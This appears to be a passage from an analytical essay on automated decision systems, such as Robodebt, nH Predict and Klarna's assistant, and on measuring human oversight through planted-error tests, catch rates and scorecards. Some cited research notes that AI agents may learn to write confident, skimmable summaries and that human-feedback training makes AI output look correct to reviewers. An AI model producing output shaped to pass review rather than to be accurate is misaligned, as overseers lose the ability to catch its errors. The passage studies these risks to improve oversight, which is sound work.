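Appeals did not stop the scheme. Some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions. The department corrected the individual cases and continued as before. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with 0.05% of the unlawful debts.

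In 2017 the department restored a manual step before averaging, among other changes to the system. About 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt, compared with about 52% in the next phase. The two phases may have covered different kinds of case, so the manual step may not explain the whole fall. From 2017–18 to 2019–20, staff and systems still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts. The manual step did not correct the basic error because the department still accepted averaged income as proof.

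#### What it saved and what it cost

The government budgeted for total savings of A$4.77bn as it extended the scheme to more years. The scheme delivered about A$406m, less than 9% of that. It cost about A$971m to introduce, run and wind up, so the net cost was about A$565m. Officials had overestimated both the number and the size of the debts. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and so paid for some of the labour it had planned to do without.

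The Royal Commission calculated those costs in 2023. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved A$475m in compensation, on top of about A$112m claimants received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Adding the new payment alone takes the net cost above A$1bn. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4bn, but that figure appears to include debts that the government refunded or cancelled. Those debts were never legitimate savings, so losing them is a different kind of cost.

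These accounts also leave out much of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths. It did not try to measure the wider harm to society, which it described as real but more subjective. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reading out the Commission's words on this.

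#### Responsibility, and what carries over to AI

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the human services department, had intentionally misled social services officials in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior social services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The other four, including the former minister and later prime minister Scott Morrison, were found not to have engaged in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission referred no one to prosecutors, because key admissions from its own investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

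Robodebt is weak evidence that oversight can decline without anyone intending it, because officials chose to remove the manual checks and two of them misled people who might have stopped the scheme. It is stronger evidence that a savings figure becomes hard to give up once it is in the budget. The Royal Commission found that stopping was "never an option" because of the focus on savings and on keeping promises.

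A modern AI system that could read payslips might make far fewer mistakes than averaging did. But an office could still use it in the same way, by promising savings that depend on having few staff, making claimants prove the system wrong, and treating the small number of appeals as a sign that all is well. The mistakes of a machine-learning system can also be harder to challenge, because they may follow no rule that anyone can identify, whereas averaging was a single rule that lawyers could examine and a court could reject across the scheme.

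The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments document the assumptions and data behind such savings forecasts and show them to the finance department. In this case, that would have raised the question of whether the remaining files would yield as much as those already checked. Staff had been checking the files most likely to contain large overpayments, so there was little reason to expect as much from the rest.

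### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Robodebt removed most of the people who checked cases. The American insurer UnitedHealth kept people in the process when it used an algorithm called nH Predict, but managers reportedly gave them targets for staying close to the algorithm's predictions.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer covers a Medicare patient in return for regular payments from the government. The less the insurer spends on care, the more it can keep. In 2020, UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company behind the nH Predict algorithm, for more than $1bn, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The algorithm predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

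According to internal documents obtained by the health news site STAT, case managers in 2022 had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023, the limit fell to 1%. Staff who missed the target could face discipline or dismissal, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. One former case manager told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

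STAT's account on the Online Journalism Awards website describes the 1% limit as an overall target. If it applied to a case manager's total, and the algorithm predicted 20 days for each of 50 patients, the case manager could exceed the predicted 1,000 days by ten. One patient who needed two more weeks would put the case manager over the limit unless other patients went home early. If the limit applied to each patient separately, it would allow less than five extra hours on a 20-day stay.

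A target like this also makes the algorithm's accuracy hard to judge. If staff end stays on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave. Developers who then trained a new version on those stays would teach it to repeat the old version's predictions. The reports don't establish that naviHealth did this.

The company denies that the algorithm decides what it will pay for. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, from KFF Health News, quotes a naviHealth spokesperson describing the predictions as "estimates only" and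 notes that the company's website advertised savings for insurers. Even if the denial is accurate, the target could still matter. If staff risk their jobs when they depart from an estimate, the estimate can influence decisions that it doesn't formally make.

*Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined three large insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, refused a larger share of requests for post-hospital care each year as it introduced automated processes, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Axios (2024). The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but other things could have changed too, and a higher refusal rate doesn't establish that the refusals were wrong. In July 2026, a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote to the same insurers after new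 inspector general reports found continuing barriers to this kind of care, according to LeadingAge, which represents care providers.

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance contracts. The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals, but that rate can't show what share of all denials were wrong.

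The documents that UnitedHealth must hand over may provide better evidence. In March 2026, the judge granted all or part of the families' requests for six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August, the parties were still arguing about whether the company could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allowed work on expert evidence to continue until April 2027. As of August 2026, no court had decided whether the algorithm had caused wrongful refusals.

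### Klarna's partial reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut back on customer-service staff and later said it had focused too much on cost. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected this to add $40m to its profits that year. The number of outsourced agents fell from about 3,000 to about 2,000.

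Besides measuring cost, the company reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that solving a problem took less than two minutes, down from 11.

In May 2025, however, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 agents by November 2025 and had saved $60m.

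Siemiatkowski gave no figures for the loss of quality, so outsiders can't tell how large it was. The earlier figures could have been accurate without showing it. If the assistant answered questions about delivery dates while people dealt with disputed debts, equal satisfaction scores might mean the assistant was doing worse, since it had the easier cases. A fair comparison would have randomly assigned similar queries to the assistant or to a person.

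### When tuning raises quality

Tuning can also make a system better, and a savings target may give someone a reason to try. Suppose an office reviews 25,000 cases at random and still makes 3,500 wrong decisions. If its reviewers started with the most doubtful cases instead, it would make about 1,470 wrong decisions for the same money, according to the error curve used earlier. Or it could cut its reviews to about 3,300, make no more mistakes than before and save £173,000. With any number of reviews between those two, it would spend less and make fewer mistakes. A rule against ever reducing the review share would prevent this improvement.

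The office can get this result reliably only if it knows how many decisions are wrong. It needs to check a random sample of all cases, including those where the system was confident, or it will miss the mistakes that the system never flags. It should try each new setting on a random half of cases first. Someone must also have the authority to reject a setting that saves money but causes too many mistakes.

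Staff have to be free to disagree with the system, or the office will learn little about its accuracy from their corrections. Robodebt's savings included gains from mistakes. The office must exclude such gains, so it should not count money from disputed debts until it has checked them. It should also keep enough trained reviewers to reverse the change. Klarna could recruit more people to answer customers' questions, but a benefits office that loses its experienced caseworkers may take years to replace them.

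## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Keeping experienced caseworkers helps claimants only if those caseworkers notice the system's mistakes. The usual assurance that a person reviews every case doesn't show that they do, because the review share is 100% whether the reviewer reads each file or approves each output in three seconds. An office can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate from a log of approvals.

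Many organisations depend on their reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. People did most of the evaluation in 74% of them.

Serious mistakes still get through. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how Deloitte, the consultancy, gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report with made-up academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An app-building agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

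### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with this bias may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A caseworker might approve a refusal that the claimant's payslips contradict, or never open the payslips because no warning appeared. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

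*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine used online crowd workers, who have a reason to finish quickly. People can also make the opposite mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

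Reviewers need to know the work as well as pay attention to it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so become less able to step in when the machines fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make this worse, because they produce plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. If developers then treat each approval as a success and train on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts, so it is better evidence of how oversight could decay than of how far it has decayed.

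Catalini and colleagues argue that oversight can also weaken more slowly, because people become experts by doing routine work. An office that automates its simple claims may stop training the caseworkers it will later need to check the difficult ones.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person signs off on decisions they cannot, in practice, judge independently. The person may lack time, evidence, expertise, authority or any incentive to object.

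Time is the easiest of these to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) gave experts in workshops 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought it worked better to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks. A rule that requires reviewers to check everything may therefore impose the method they find least useful.

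### Green's argument against oversight rules

Rules that require human review may even do harm, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which surveys 41 policies and policy documents. Some of these policies forbid fully automated decisions, but an office can comply by having someone approve the algorithm's decisions without checking them. Others rely on officials' discretion to override the algorithm, although in most studies people override it in the wrong cases. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight but don't define it.

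Green supports this with evidence from real use. Police in London judged facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number detained. Training and instructions to verify the output haven't eliminated automation bias, and explaining an algorithm's reasoning sometimes leads people to trust it more when it is wrong.

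Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. Once a person has to sign off on each decision, officials can defend a system they wouldn't trust on its own. If it fails, the blame falls on a caseworker who had no say in buying it. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court had concerns about errors and bias in such programs, but relied on the judges' discretion to deal with them. The same objection may apply to WISeR's clinician reviews.

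Green would still allow review, but would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. This is a reasonable burden of proof. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is less well supported, because much of the evidence comes from experiments on laypeople, and Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an exception. They overrode many of the errors made by the algorithm that screens their cases. An office can't tell from the literature whether its own reviewers are more like the Allegheny staff or the London police.

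### Experiments with planted mistakes

Experiments are most informative when researchers plant the mistakes themselves, because they then know exactly how many there are to find. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures supposedly copied from company reports by an AI but actually prepared by the researchers. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

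The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules on what counted as a valid figure, even though every screen showed the rules. A benefits office should expect a similar gap between how often its reviewers catch mistyped incomes and how often they catch misapplied regulations.

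Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions at random. Some workers had to correct every figure they marked as wrong, which led them to flag fewer mistakes but also raise fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting with three wrong figures in a row made a clear difference. People who were sceptical about AI caught more mistakes than those who liked it.

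In a smaller study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). Without review, all 71 would have gone through.

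Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are is no substitute for testing them. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone their results. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants also seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

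Experts can also use AI advice critically and benefit from it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and comments. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, without telling the experts. If one altered score and one sound score were picked at random, someone using the experts' ratings to tell which was altered would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

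On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the AI's help cut the experts' average error from 0.87 points to 0.73. The AI's own average error was 0.55, but this comparison favours the AI because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. The gap may therefore not mean that the experts made the scores less accurate.

Reviewers may be most useful when they check things the machine doesn't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that paired a person with a team of AI agents. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors, but noticing those errors often required scientific judgment or looking at the plots. The agents were better at finding faults in code and logs.

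### Airport screening

Airports already plant mistakes in ordinary work. Their system, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that the threat was fictional. Many countries require the system. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

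The fictional threats may also help screeners find real ones. People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on students who were looking for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, and detection on the ordinary trials rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with very few false alarms. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials.

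If the same holds in a benefits office, planting only wrong payments would make reviewers better at protecting the budget but not claimants, so the office has to plant wrong refusals too.

Less public evidence comes from airports themselves. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with those that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the effect.

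Hit rates can also overstate screeners' skill when the test images look artificial. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the fictional threats. When the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The raters knew that the images were artificial and had just learned what flaws to look for, so they may have noticed more flaws than a screener at work would.

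### Running the test in an office

For example, staff at the office that runs System B review 25,000 cases a year, or about 2,000 a month. The office could test these reviewers as follows.

1. Someone outside the review team collects 60 cases that the system got wrong, ideally real mistakes that came to light through appeals or audits, with the names and dates changed. They should include misapplied rules as well as slips. Each file must contain enough evidence for a careful reviewer to find the mistake. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores as invalid.
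2. The organiser mixes the 60 cases into a month's ordinary work. Reviewers know that the office runs such tests, but not when, or which cases are planted. They have the usual time limit and the usual override form, because Beck and colleagues' results suggest that extra paperwork affects how many mistakes people flag.
3. The organiser counts how many of the 60 the reviewers correct. This gives the catch rate.
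4. An experienced caseworker decides a random sample of ordinary cases afresh, without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The comparison shows how often reviewers change a correct output, which is the false alarm rate, and how many real mistakes they approve.
5. The office repeats the test at regular intervals, and whenever it changes the system or the time allowed for review.

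Suppose the reviewers correct 45 of the 60. The catch rate is 75%, but another 60 cases might have given a different figure. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives a range of roughly 63% to 84%, which is precise enough to tell good review from useless review but not to detect modest changes. If the next test gives 36 out of 60, or 60%, the 15-point fall could still be due to chance. The same fall with 300 cases in each test would almost certainly not be.

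Even a low false alarm rate can cancel most of the benefit of review, because most outputs are correct. Suppose the office randomly selects the 25,000 cases it reviews each year, the system gets 4% of them wrong, and reviewers fix 75% of the wrong outputs but also wrongly change 3% of the correct ones. They fix 750 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and introduce errors into 720 of the 24,000 correct ones, so a year of review leaves the office with only 30 fewer wrong decisions.

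If *e* is the system's error rate, *q* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, review reduces mistakes only when

*e* × *q* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Review also has to save more than it costs. At £360 a mistake, 750 corrections with no false alarms would be worth £270,000, more than the £200,000 the reviews cost. With a false alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would spoil 240 correct outputs, and the benefit would fall to about £184,000, less than the reviews cost.

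The test is fairly cheap. At £8 a review, reviewing 60 planted cases every quarter would cost £1,920 a year, about 1% of the review budget, plus the time needed to prepare the cases and carry out the second review.

The test needs repeating because a catch rate applies only to the system and working conditions under which it was measured. A better system makes fewer mistakes, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them because they are rarer. If the error rate falls from 4% to 1% and the catch rate from 75% to 50%, the share of wrong outputs that get through still halves, from 1% to 0.5%, but the case for paying reviewers weakens. A system's accuracy also doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

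### What a low override rate means

An override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is much easier to collect than a catch rate, but the same override rate can occur with very different catch rates. Suppose reviewers in two offices each change 1% of outputs, and every change is correct. In the first office, the system gets 1.25% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. In the second, the system gets 5% wrong and reviewers catch 20%. Over 100,000 cases, reviewers miss 250 errors in the first office and 4,000 in the second.

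Planting known mistakes distinguishes the two offices. If each office gets 60, reviewers in the first should catch about 48 and those in the second about 12. Each office can then estimate how often the system is wrong by dividing its rate of correct overrides by its catch rate. The estimate is 1.25% (1% ÷ 0.8) for the first office and 5% (1% ÷ 0.2) for the second.

A minimum override rate wouldn't solve the problem. Some official guidance that Green examined warns that a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But reviewers of a good system could meet the minimum only by changing correct decisions.

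The test also doesn't cover cases that no reviewer sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag mistakes in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real mistakes among them, 17 jurisdictions reached the target. With perfect correction, 21 did. With the 60% success rate and continued ordinary review of unflagged cases, 24 did. In the simulation, reviewing unflagged cases helped more than correcting every real mistake among the flagged ones.

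### How the test can go wrong

The planted cases may be too easy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on AI-generated research, argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training on human feedback makes output look correct to human judges. An organiser who invents mistakes by hand may therefore plant ones that people find easily.

The second review can reveal this. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of planted mistakes, and their correct overrides amount to 1% of all outputs. A second reviewer re-examines 400 ordinary cases that the first reviewers approved and finds 12 wrong, or 3%. Real mistakes therefore make up about 4% of outputs, and the first reviewers are catching only a quarter of them. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true catch rate is probably between 16% and 37%, far below 75%. The office should use the 12 missed cases to build its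 next test.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, as some airport screeners do. A planted file might have an unusual reference number or a claimant with no history. The organiser can check for this by mixing old planted cases with ordinary ones and asking reviewers to pick out the planted ones. If they do much better than chance, the test has been measuring how well they recognise planted cases rather than how well they catch errors.

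If a reviewer misses a planted mistake, it must not affect anyone. The fake bombs in airport screening tests exist only on a screen, but a fake refusal could trigger a letter or stop a payment. The office should use copies of closed cases or invented claimants, block them from the letter and payment systems, and check that the block works before the first test. At least two people need the list of planted cases, in case one is away. The office has to remove these cases from its savings figures and from any data it uses to train the system. Testing also takes a little reviewing time away from genuine claimants, since 60 cases at 15 minutes each take 15 hours.

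Staff may feel spied on, with some reason. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but class this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance, and warn that managers could reuse the data to judge individuals. Each reviewer usually sees too few cases to support such judgments. If 12 reviewers share the 60 cases equally, each sees five, and if a reviewer catches three of the five, the 95% interval for that reviewer's catch rate is 23% to 88%. Managers should therefore report results for the whole team, and agree with staff in advance how the results will be used.

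Mitchell and colleagues also mention Goodhart's law. Reviewers who must meet a target catch rate can do it by flagging anything doubtful, so an office that puts the catch rate on a scorecard should include the false alarm rate too.

Reviewers may have a low catch rate because they are careless, have too little time, or lack access to the documents that would expose the mistakes. If the office suspects the time limit, it can give a random half of its reviewers 15 minutes a case and the other half six, plant the same mistakes in both groups' work, and compare the catch rates.

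## Choosing measures that reward oversight

Knowing the catch rate won't help claimants much if the office still renews its systems on savings alone. The office can bring oversight into the decision by estimating the cost of wrong decisions and subtracting it from the saving, or by considering weighted oversight scores alongside the saving. It can also set gates, which are minimum standards a system must meet before any saving counts. All three methods depend on measures that are hard to fake.

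### Six measures

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors corrected ÷ errors planted | The planted-error test | The organiser plants easy errors |
| Wrong decisions in a random sample | Wrong decisions ÷ decisions re-examined | Cases that an outsider picks and a caseworker decides afresh | The team keeps awkward cases out of the pool |
| Time to correct an error | Errors put right within 30 days of the decision ÷ all errors found | Dates in case and payment records | Staff start the clock when they admit the error |
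| Overturn rate with appeal rate | Appeal rate × overturn rate ÷ share of refusals that are wrong | Appeal records and the random sample | The office concedes strong appeals early and records them as withdrawn |
| Rehearsed return to manual work | Urgent cases decided correctly and on time ÷ urgent cases due | A timed drill with the system off | Managers know the date and bring in extra staff |
| Protected review hours | Hours spent reviewing ÷ hours the office requires | Budget, payroll and review log | Reviewers do other work in the funded hours |

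The random sample matters most because it shows how many mistakes remain after all checks are finished. Caseworkers will disagree about whether some of these are mistakes. If two people decide each sampled case separately and a third settles any differences, it is harder for the team to dismiss awkward findings as matters of judgment.

The catch rate covers only the files that reviewers open. If System B runs on the same software as System A, its reviewers correct 2,500 of 4,000 wrong outputs, or 62.5%, even if they catch 75% of the errors they see. Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking the wider figure, the share of seriously wrong outputs that people correct before those outputs have any effect.

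An overturn rate is misleading without an appeal rate. Suppose two systems each refuse 20,000 claims a year. Under System A, 10% of refusals are wrong, 2% of the people refused appeal, and half of those appeals succeed. Under System B, 4% of refusals are wrong, 5% of the people refused appeal, and a fifth of those appeals succeed. An agency could take System A's low appeal rate as a sign of satisfaction and System B's low overturn rate as a sign of accuracy. Appeals reverse 200 refusals under each system, correcting a tenth of System A's 2,000 wrong refusals and a quarter of System B's 800.

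The average time to correction leaves out errors that staff never correct, so an office can improve its average by leaving the hardest cases open. The share of errors corrected within 30 days avoids this problem because a case still open after that counts as a failure.

The shutdown drill needs a realistic aim. If the £12 cost of a manual decision was all staff time at £32 an hour, each decision took 22.5 minutes, and the full caseload took 37,500 hours a year. System B's reviewers work 6,250 hours a year, enough to decide a sixth of the cases by hand. That would cover urgent claims, such as those from people with no money for food, if these are a tenth of the total. The office could therefore switch the system off for a day without warning and count how many of that day's 40 urgent cases staff decide correctly and on time.

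Tracking protected review hours reveals cuts in review time that the review share misses, though it doesn't measure whether anyone catches a mistake. The earlier cut from 15 minutes a review to six, for example, would reduce protected hours from 6,250 to 2,500. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions and recording the average time per case.

### A scorecard for systems A and B

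The scorecard below uses the earlier two-system example and the 75% catch rate from the planted-error test. A dagger (†) marks numbers invented for this scorecard.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on running costs | £1.10m | £0.90m |
| Catch rate | No reviewers | 75% |
| Wrong decisions in a random sample | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Errors put right within 30 days | 20%† | 60%† |
| Refusals appealed / appeals won | 2%† / 50%† | 5%† / 20%† |
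| Wrong refusals that appeals correct | 10%† | 25%† |
| Urgent cases handled with the system off | 8 of 40† | 36 of 40† |
| Review hours funded, out of 6,250 required† | 0 | 6,250 |

For the weighted method, suppose the office scores each of the six oversight measures from 0 to 100. It uses the percentages directly as scores and counts the two appeal lines as one measure. The random sample scores 100 if it has no errors and 0 if its error rate is 5% or more. System A then averages 12 points for oversight and System B averages 70.

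Suppose the office's gates require that the share of wrong decisions stay at or below its present 2%, and that staff can handle 80% of urgent cases by hand. These point scales and limits are also invented.

| How the office decides | System A | System B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving alone | £1.10m | £0.90m | A |
| Priced at £60 a wrong decision | £0.98m | £0.93m | A |
| Priced at £360 a wrong decision | £0.38m | £1.08m | B |
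| Equal weights, saving scored in proportion to the best | 56 points | 76 points | B |
| Equal weights, best saving scores 100 and worst scores 0 | 56 points | 35 points | A |
| Gates, then saving | Fails | Passes | B |

### Pricing wrong decisions

Pricing mistakes gives an office a reason to prevent each further one, as long as prevention costs less than the harm. The price doesn't have to be exact, because System B comes out ahead at any price above £80 per mistake.

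A team that prefers System A can argue for a low price per mistake, and the table shows that £60 would be low enough. It could also try to have only refusals reversed on appeal counted as mistakes. Each system has 200 of these, so the two would look equally accurate and System A would win by £200,000 at any price. The office therefore has to take its count from the random sample.

An average price per mistake can hide severe harm. A £300 average could mean that 99 people each lose £50 and one person loses about £25,000 through an eviction. The office has no more reason to prevent the eviction than any other mistake if they all have the same price. Setting separate prices for different types of mistake helps, but each new price is another estimate that people can dispute.

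Some benefits of oversight are very hard to price. If there is a one-in-50 chance each year of a failure that costs £2m, being able to switch the system off in time is worth £40,000 a year, but only £4,000 if the chance is one in 500. An office with a two-year-old system has little evidence to tell which chance is closer. Pricing also treats breaking the law as an expense, but Robodebt would have been unlawful even if it had made money.

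### Adding weighted scores

With a weight of *w* on savings, the total score is

*w* × savings score + (1 − *w*) × oversight score.

This can include things nobody knows how to price, such as how clearly a letter explains a refusal. Publishing the weights also shows what the office values. According to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, the institute argues in its report on AI governance that choices about what to measure "reflect societal priorities and values".

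But a weighted score lets savings make up for weak oversight. When the office scores each system's savings in proportion to the highest, £11,000 of savings earns System B one point. If savings and oversight have equal weights, a point of oversight is also worth £11,000. System B's catch rate contributes 12.5 points to its oversight average, so a supplier whose reviewers caught nothing could offset that with £137,500 of extra savings. The panel might approve this trade-off without noticing.

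The scoring scale can matter as much as the weights. Both weighted rows in the table use the same evidence and equal weights, but they rank different systems first. When each saving is scored in proportion to the best one, System B wins as long as savings have less than about 76% of the weight. When the worst saving is scored as zero, that limit falls to about 37%. An official who wants a particular winner can therefore change the scale and leave the weights alone, so the office should set both before it sees any bids.

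Weighted scores can also reward useless oversight. Suppose System B's reviewers stop catching mistakes, so that 4% of its decisions are wrong, the same as System A's. If the other measures don't change, System B's oversight score falls to 49, and most of those points come from the drill, the funded hours and quick corrections. With savings scored in proportion to the best, System B still beats System A overall by 65 points to 56, even though it costs £200,000 more.

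Suppliers will look for the cheapest way to raise a weighted score, and preparing for a drill may cost less than training reviewers. Weighted scores are safest for choosing between systems that all meet the minimum standards.

### Setting gates

With a gate, savings can't make up for poor oversight. System A makes twice as many mistakes as the limit allows, so it fails however much it saves. Gates suit legal rights, such as the right to appeal to a person, and emergency arrangements that have to work when the office needs them.

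Oversight measures may reward bare compliance. Horton reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism that measures of AI governance often record whether an organisation has completed a risk assessment or published its principles, rather than what happened to people. An office could complete the assessment, publish its principles and appoint a reviewer without catching any mistakes.

A requirement based on results is harder to meet only on paper, and it is fairer to accurate systems. If the office instead required a catch rate of 60%, it would reject a system that got only 0.5% of cases wrong without any reviewers, but accept System B, which makes three times as many mistakes.

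Even a minimum standard for results gives a supplier no reason to exceed it. NHS trusts, for example, clustered at their 92% pass mark. Suppose a supplier offers System C, which is System B with fewer reviews. On the error curve used earlier, about 17,300 reviews leave 2,000 wrong decisions, exactly the limit, so System C passes. It also saves £61,000 more than System B, so it wins. But it makes 500 more wrong decisions, which cost £180,000 at £360 each.

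Results near the limit also depend on chance. A sample of 400 of System A's decisions would contain about 16 wrong ones, giving a 95% interval of 2.5% to 6.4%, so System A clearly fails the 2% limit. A sample of the same size from System B would contain about six, giving an interval of 0.7% to 3.2%, so System B could be above or below the limit. The office would need a sample of about 3,000 to bring System B's whole interval below 2%, which would cost £36,000 at £12 per case. A gate that uses smaller samples can exclude bad systems more reliably than it can confirm that a system is good.

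The best arrangement is usually to set a few gates, then compare the systems that pass by their savings, with mistakes priced in. The gates exclude System A. At £360 a mistake, System B is worth £1.08m and System C £0.96m, so System B ranks first. The office still gains from preventing mistakes after a system passes the gates, and no saving can make up for being unable to pay urgent claims.

### Oversight measures for AI laboratories

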